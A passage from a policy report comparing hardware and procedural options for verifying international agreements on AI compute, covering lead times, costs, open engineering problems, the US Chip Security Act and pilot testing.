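The proofs also work with whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded fractions, so the proven output can differ slightly from the one the customer received. Reproducing the accelerator's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. zkLLM also requires the developer to publish the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. Newer research can hide the architecture, but only for convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images.

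Even a perfect proof would show only that a declared job was genuine, not that the cluster did nothing else, so the verifier would still need the taps. Proofs of this kind don't solve the shared test case either. The developer has to run the model on the verifier's questions to produce the proof, so it would see them. A test with secret questions would still need the closed room or some other way to hide the questions.

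## The research and development each option needs

Zero-knowledge proofs are probably the furthest from use, but none of the other options is ready for use between two rival states. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so a government that waits for a crisis can't make up all the lost time by spending more.

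The table compares the five options. Some of its lead times and costs are forecasts, while others are targets the designers set for themselves.

| Option | What exists | What is missing | Who must cooperate | Stated lead time | Cost | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chips under guard | Nvidia's confidential computing, cameras, seals | Agreed procedures for guarding and liveness checks | Owner, inspectors, and the chipmaker for updates | Inspections could start immediately (Scher and Thiergart) | Guards, plus a 1.5–39% slowdown when running models | That nobody copied a key earlier, and that the chip has no trojan |
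| Improved accelerators | Open designs for a root of trust | Vetted designs for the other security features, and a way to match a chip to its design | Chip designers and foundries | 3.7–7.9 years (Petrie and Aarne) | Unknown | That the rest of the chip obeys the secure part |
| Enclosures around existing accelerators | Banks' security modules, one power-monitoring prototype | A well-cooled enclosure, a guarantee processor, checking software | Data-centre owners and both governments | Under two years for one version (Scher and Thiergart) | Target: at most 1–2% extra, or 20% with high-level support (Petrie and Aarne) | Resistance to a state that can practise, and the false-alarm rate |
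| Controlled site | Air gaps, data diodes, treaty inspections | A detailed design for a site that two rivals share | Both governments, the host country, the staff | A few years, as part of a wider scheme (Harack and colleagues) | About $3 million for 100 accelerators, plus the building and staff | That the verdict is correct |
| Cross-checked devices | Commercial taps and splitters, a simulated gateway | Gateway hardware, and exact repetition of training and of the largest models | Both governments and the developer, but not the accelerator's maker | Target: weeks or months to deploy (Cankaya) | Target: under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% (Cankaya) | How the whole system holds up under attack |

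### What the lead times measure

It would be a mistake to read the lead times as a ranking, because they start and finish at different points.

The estimate for improved accelerators covers the time from when manufacturers begin work until the new chips have displaced the old ones in frontier AI. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1–4 years. Based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the old generation would then take another 2.7–3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If every manufacturer started in January 2027, the change would be complete between September 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the growth in computing slowed, because old chips would stay useful for longer.

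The estimate for an enclosure stops much earlier, once engineers have designed and tested one version that they could fit to existing chips. It excludes making and installing the thousands of copies that a production cluster would need. Scher and Thiergart published the estimate two years ago, and the one flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention only measures power. The estimate may still be right, since it presumably assumes a funded project with a clear plan, while Cankaya says the field is short of people and lacks a shared vision of what to build.

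Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They chose that date because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may still be using them for AI well after that. That date is close and nobody has publicly tested the full device, so many of those data centres will open without it. That makes retrofitting more important, since the alternative is to wait until a whole generation of chips is no longer useful.

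Cankaya's "weeks or months" is also a requirement rather than a forecast. It covers only deployment and assumes that suppliers can already make the parts and quickly increase production. The gateway that cleans outgoing traffic exists only as a simulation, so the time to develop it must be added to that figure.

Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. This is longer than the estimate for an enclosure, partly because it covers both the neutral site and the recording devices.

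The costs are also hard to compare. If 16 H100s cost $500,000, the chips in a production cluster of 100,000 accelerators cost about $3.1 billion. Cankaya's 10% ceiling would then be about $310 million, and the 1% ideal about $31 million. The hard drives for a year of outgoing traffic would cost an estimated €22.5 million, which is most of the $31 million.

Petrie and Aarne guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at about 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation requires the device, and 20% if it has high-level support. They consider the total cost of the data centre, including the building and its power supply. Both sets of figures describe what owners might accept, not suppliers' prices.

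### Which engineering problems have moved

Baker and colleagues list eleven open tasks for three kinds of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, and analogue sensors that measure properties such as power use. Petrie and Aarne divide the work on flexHEG into four projects. The first two are a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor. The third is an accurate compute graph, a map of the operations in an AI computation and the data that pass between them. The fourth is software that automatically checks whether the computation followed the rules.

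The clearest progress since early 2025 has been in repeating a developer's work. Baker and colleagues want tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. For example, a developer might save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that the verifier can repeat a few of the stretches in between. A cheating developer could try to forge a series of copies in which each stretch looks right, although the model came from somewhere else. The bit-for-bit repetition that Cankaya demonstrated in 2026 makes such forgeries harder, because the developer can no longer blame small differences on rounding. But Cankaya's tests covered models in use, not training, and an exact match doesn't show that the training data were what the developer claimed.

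Research on taps has progressed from describing them to simulating them. Baker and colleagues also set the harder task of using the traffic between accelerators to establish that a cluster ran only the declared job. That traffic never reaches a gateway at the edge of the data centre. Chip inspection has advanced too, mostly for simple chips whose designers avoid cells that look alike.

Two other tasks now look harder than they did. One is to identify the code on a chip, and the location of the model and data in its memory, even if the developer tries to disguise them. The Gemini test ran into a mild form of this problem when Google's proprietary code proved too extensive for the planned checks, even though Google wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The other is to protect servers from their owners. Since Baker and colleagues published their list in July 2025, researchers have broken the memory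 protection of current servers with equipment costing under $200, and nobody has publicly demonstrated an enclosure that would keep attackers out of a rack of accelerators.

Baker and colleagues also want a way to predict how fast an honest job could run and how much power it should use. Suppose a job ran at 30% of the chips' peak speed when 45% was possible. The developer could have finished it in two-thirds of the time and hidden other work in the remaining third. Without a good prediction, the verifier can't tell hidden work from inefficient code. Cankaya points to Amodo Design's first test of memory wiping, a different approach to the problem of hidden work.

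A retrofitted guarantee processor conflicts with the security that chips already have. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging the processor into a spare expansion slot, from which it could read the accelerator's memory directly. Each tray in one of Nvidia's large racks has eight slots for drives, and some may be empty. But Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory. Either Nvidia would have to change this, or the cluster would have to run without confidential mode. A third party can therefore build the device without Nvidia, but the device may not be able to collect the best data.

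Most of this work so far consists of reports and small prototypes. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the flexHEG reports, and MIRI employs Cankaya. OpenMined, AVERI and Google have carried out the most realistic test of confidential evaluation. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, could fund more work.

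### The time that politics takes

A controlled site needs the least new technology. Engineers could build one from locks, data diodes and ordinary servers, but two governments would first have to agree on where to put it, who would guard it, which rooms inspectors could enter and when staff could leave. Scher and Thiergart's claim that inspections could start immediately also assumes that the owner would admit inspectors. Such agreements can take years to negotiate. The talks that led to the INF Treaty opened in 1981 and took six years, including a long breakdown.

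The other options could also face political delays. Rivals would have to decide who may sign updates for an enclosure's guarantee processor, or how many mismatches between cross-checked machines should trigger an investigation. Improved accelerators would require manufacturers to publish parts of their designs, and a government might have to force them to do so.

Engineering and negotiation can happen at the same time. If a device takes two years to develop and a treaty takes one, starting both now takes two years, while waiting for the treaty before starting development takes three. Early engineering may also change what negotiators are willing to discuss. Cankaya argues that the rules they consider will depend largely on whether anyone can verify them. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that investment, pilots and attack tests will determine whether states have a few immature options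 or many proven ones.

Building too early is risky, however. An enclosure designed only by British and American engineers would give China another foreign device to distrust, and its checking software might be written for a rule that nobody adopts. These are reasons to work on general-purpose parts and to involve Chinese engineers before the design is final.

Some verification methods can be used before the engineering is finished. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and say that these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Intelligence gathering may not need the other side's consent. It is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

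### The US Chip Security Act

The strongest government demand for verifiable accelerators comes from American export controls. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. US senators introduced the original version in May 2025, and it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

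By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

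The industry's main technical objection has weakened. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its location software.

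It seems the act could pay for the security that verification needs, because a smuggler, like a cheating developer, can open the chip in private and try to extract its key. American data centres use the same chip models, so keys that resisted smugglers would help secure chips there too.

The act would not necessarily create that demand. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a detailed version of the act from June, would let the Commerce Department accept on-site audits or a reliable company's sworn count of its chips instead of electronic checks. It calls for techniques that are already feasible when the act becomes law, and it does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The final text may differ.

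Electronic location checks are also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate of 100–500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest figure would pay for very little new chip development. Using existing cloud servers could reduce the cost of location checks, and a demonstration with H100s used Google's servers.

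More money for security could come later. Under Huizenga's text, the department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering, and to estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. That estimate would help verification if the department published it. The department could then require the stronger mechanisms within another two years. If the act became law in December 2026, the first such requirement could come as late as December 2030. It would apply only to chips exported after it took effect.

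Manufacturers might move sooner if better security let them sell more. Under Huizenga's text, the department would consider whether it could relax some export rules for chips with these mechanisms. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how foreign customers use chips could replace some bans and increase American companies' revenue. This is the most plausible way for export controls to lead to serious hardware security, because it gives manufacturers a reason to do more than the minimum required.

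Even a very secure key would give a foreign verifier little assurance. Huizenga's text exempts chips in the United States, the ones a Chinese verifier would want to check. The department would decide which companies and location servers to trust, and the text gives other governments no way to examine the chips' design.

A foreign developer might trust the chips less than before. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a compulsory mechanism to disrupt or disable chips. Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern, because it does not direct the department to require kill switches or anything else that meaningfully undermines the chips' cybersecurity. But according to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence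 before connecting. A Chinese company would then depend on an American licence to keep its computers running.

### Work that every option needs

Independent attack testing would help whichever option governments choose. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies and intelligence agencies do some of it, and that NIST run a contest. Agencies alone would not be enough, because they might keep their findings secret. A useful test would let outside teams work unsupervised for months on several identical devices, then record the cost of the first successful attack and of the tenth. The cost of the tenth matters more for a production cluster, where an attacker would usually need to break into more than one device.

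Small pilots can test procedures before the hardware is ready. Researchers could repeat the Gemini test with a neutral host and check whether the tested weights match those that serve customers. After that, two friendly governments could try it with each other's models. They would risk less than rival governments would, but they would still have to agree on who holds the keys and what happens when a check fails.

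Inspection methods matter for every option that relies on a chip, but inspecting accelerators is expensive. At $31,250 each, destroying 300 H100s to look for trojans would cost about $9.4 million, three times the price of an audit cluster of 100. Research could start more cheaply with a simple chip, such as one that could protect a key or compare two results. Laboratories in rival countries could each examine samples from the same batch, some deliberately altered, and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

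The first audit cluster could start by running public models, before anyone trusts it with secrets. Its operators could use these runs to measure the normal error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below one in a million, the cluster would have to complete about three million jobs without a fault. At 10,000 jobs a day, that would take 300 days, so if the cluster opened only after a treaty took effect, its operators could spend most of the first year measuring how reliable its results are.
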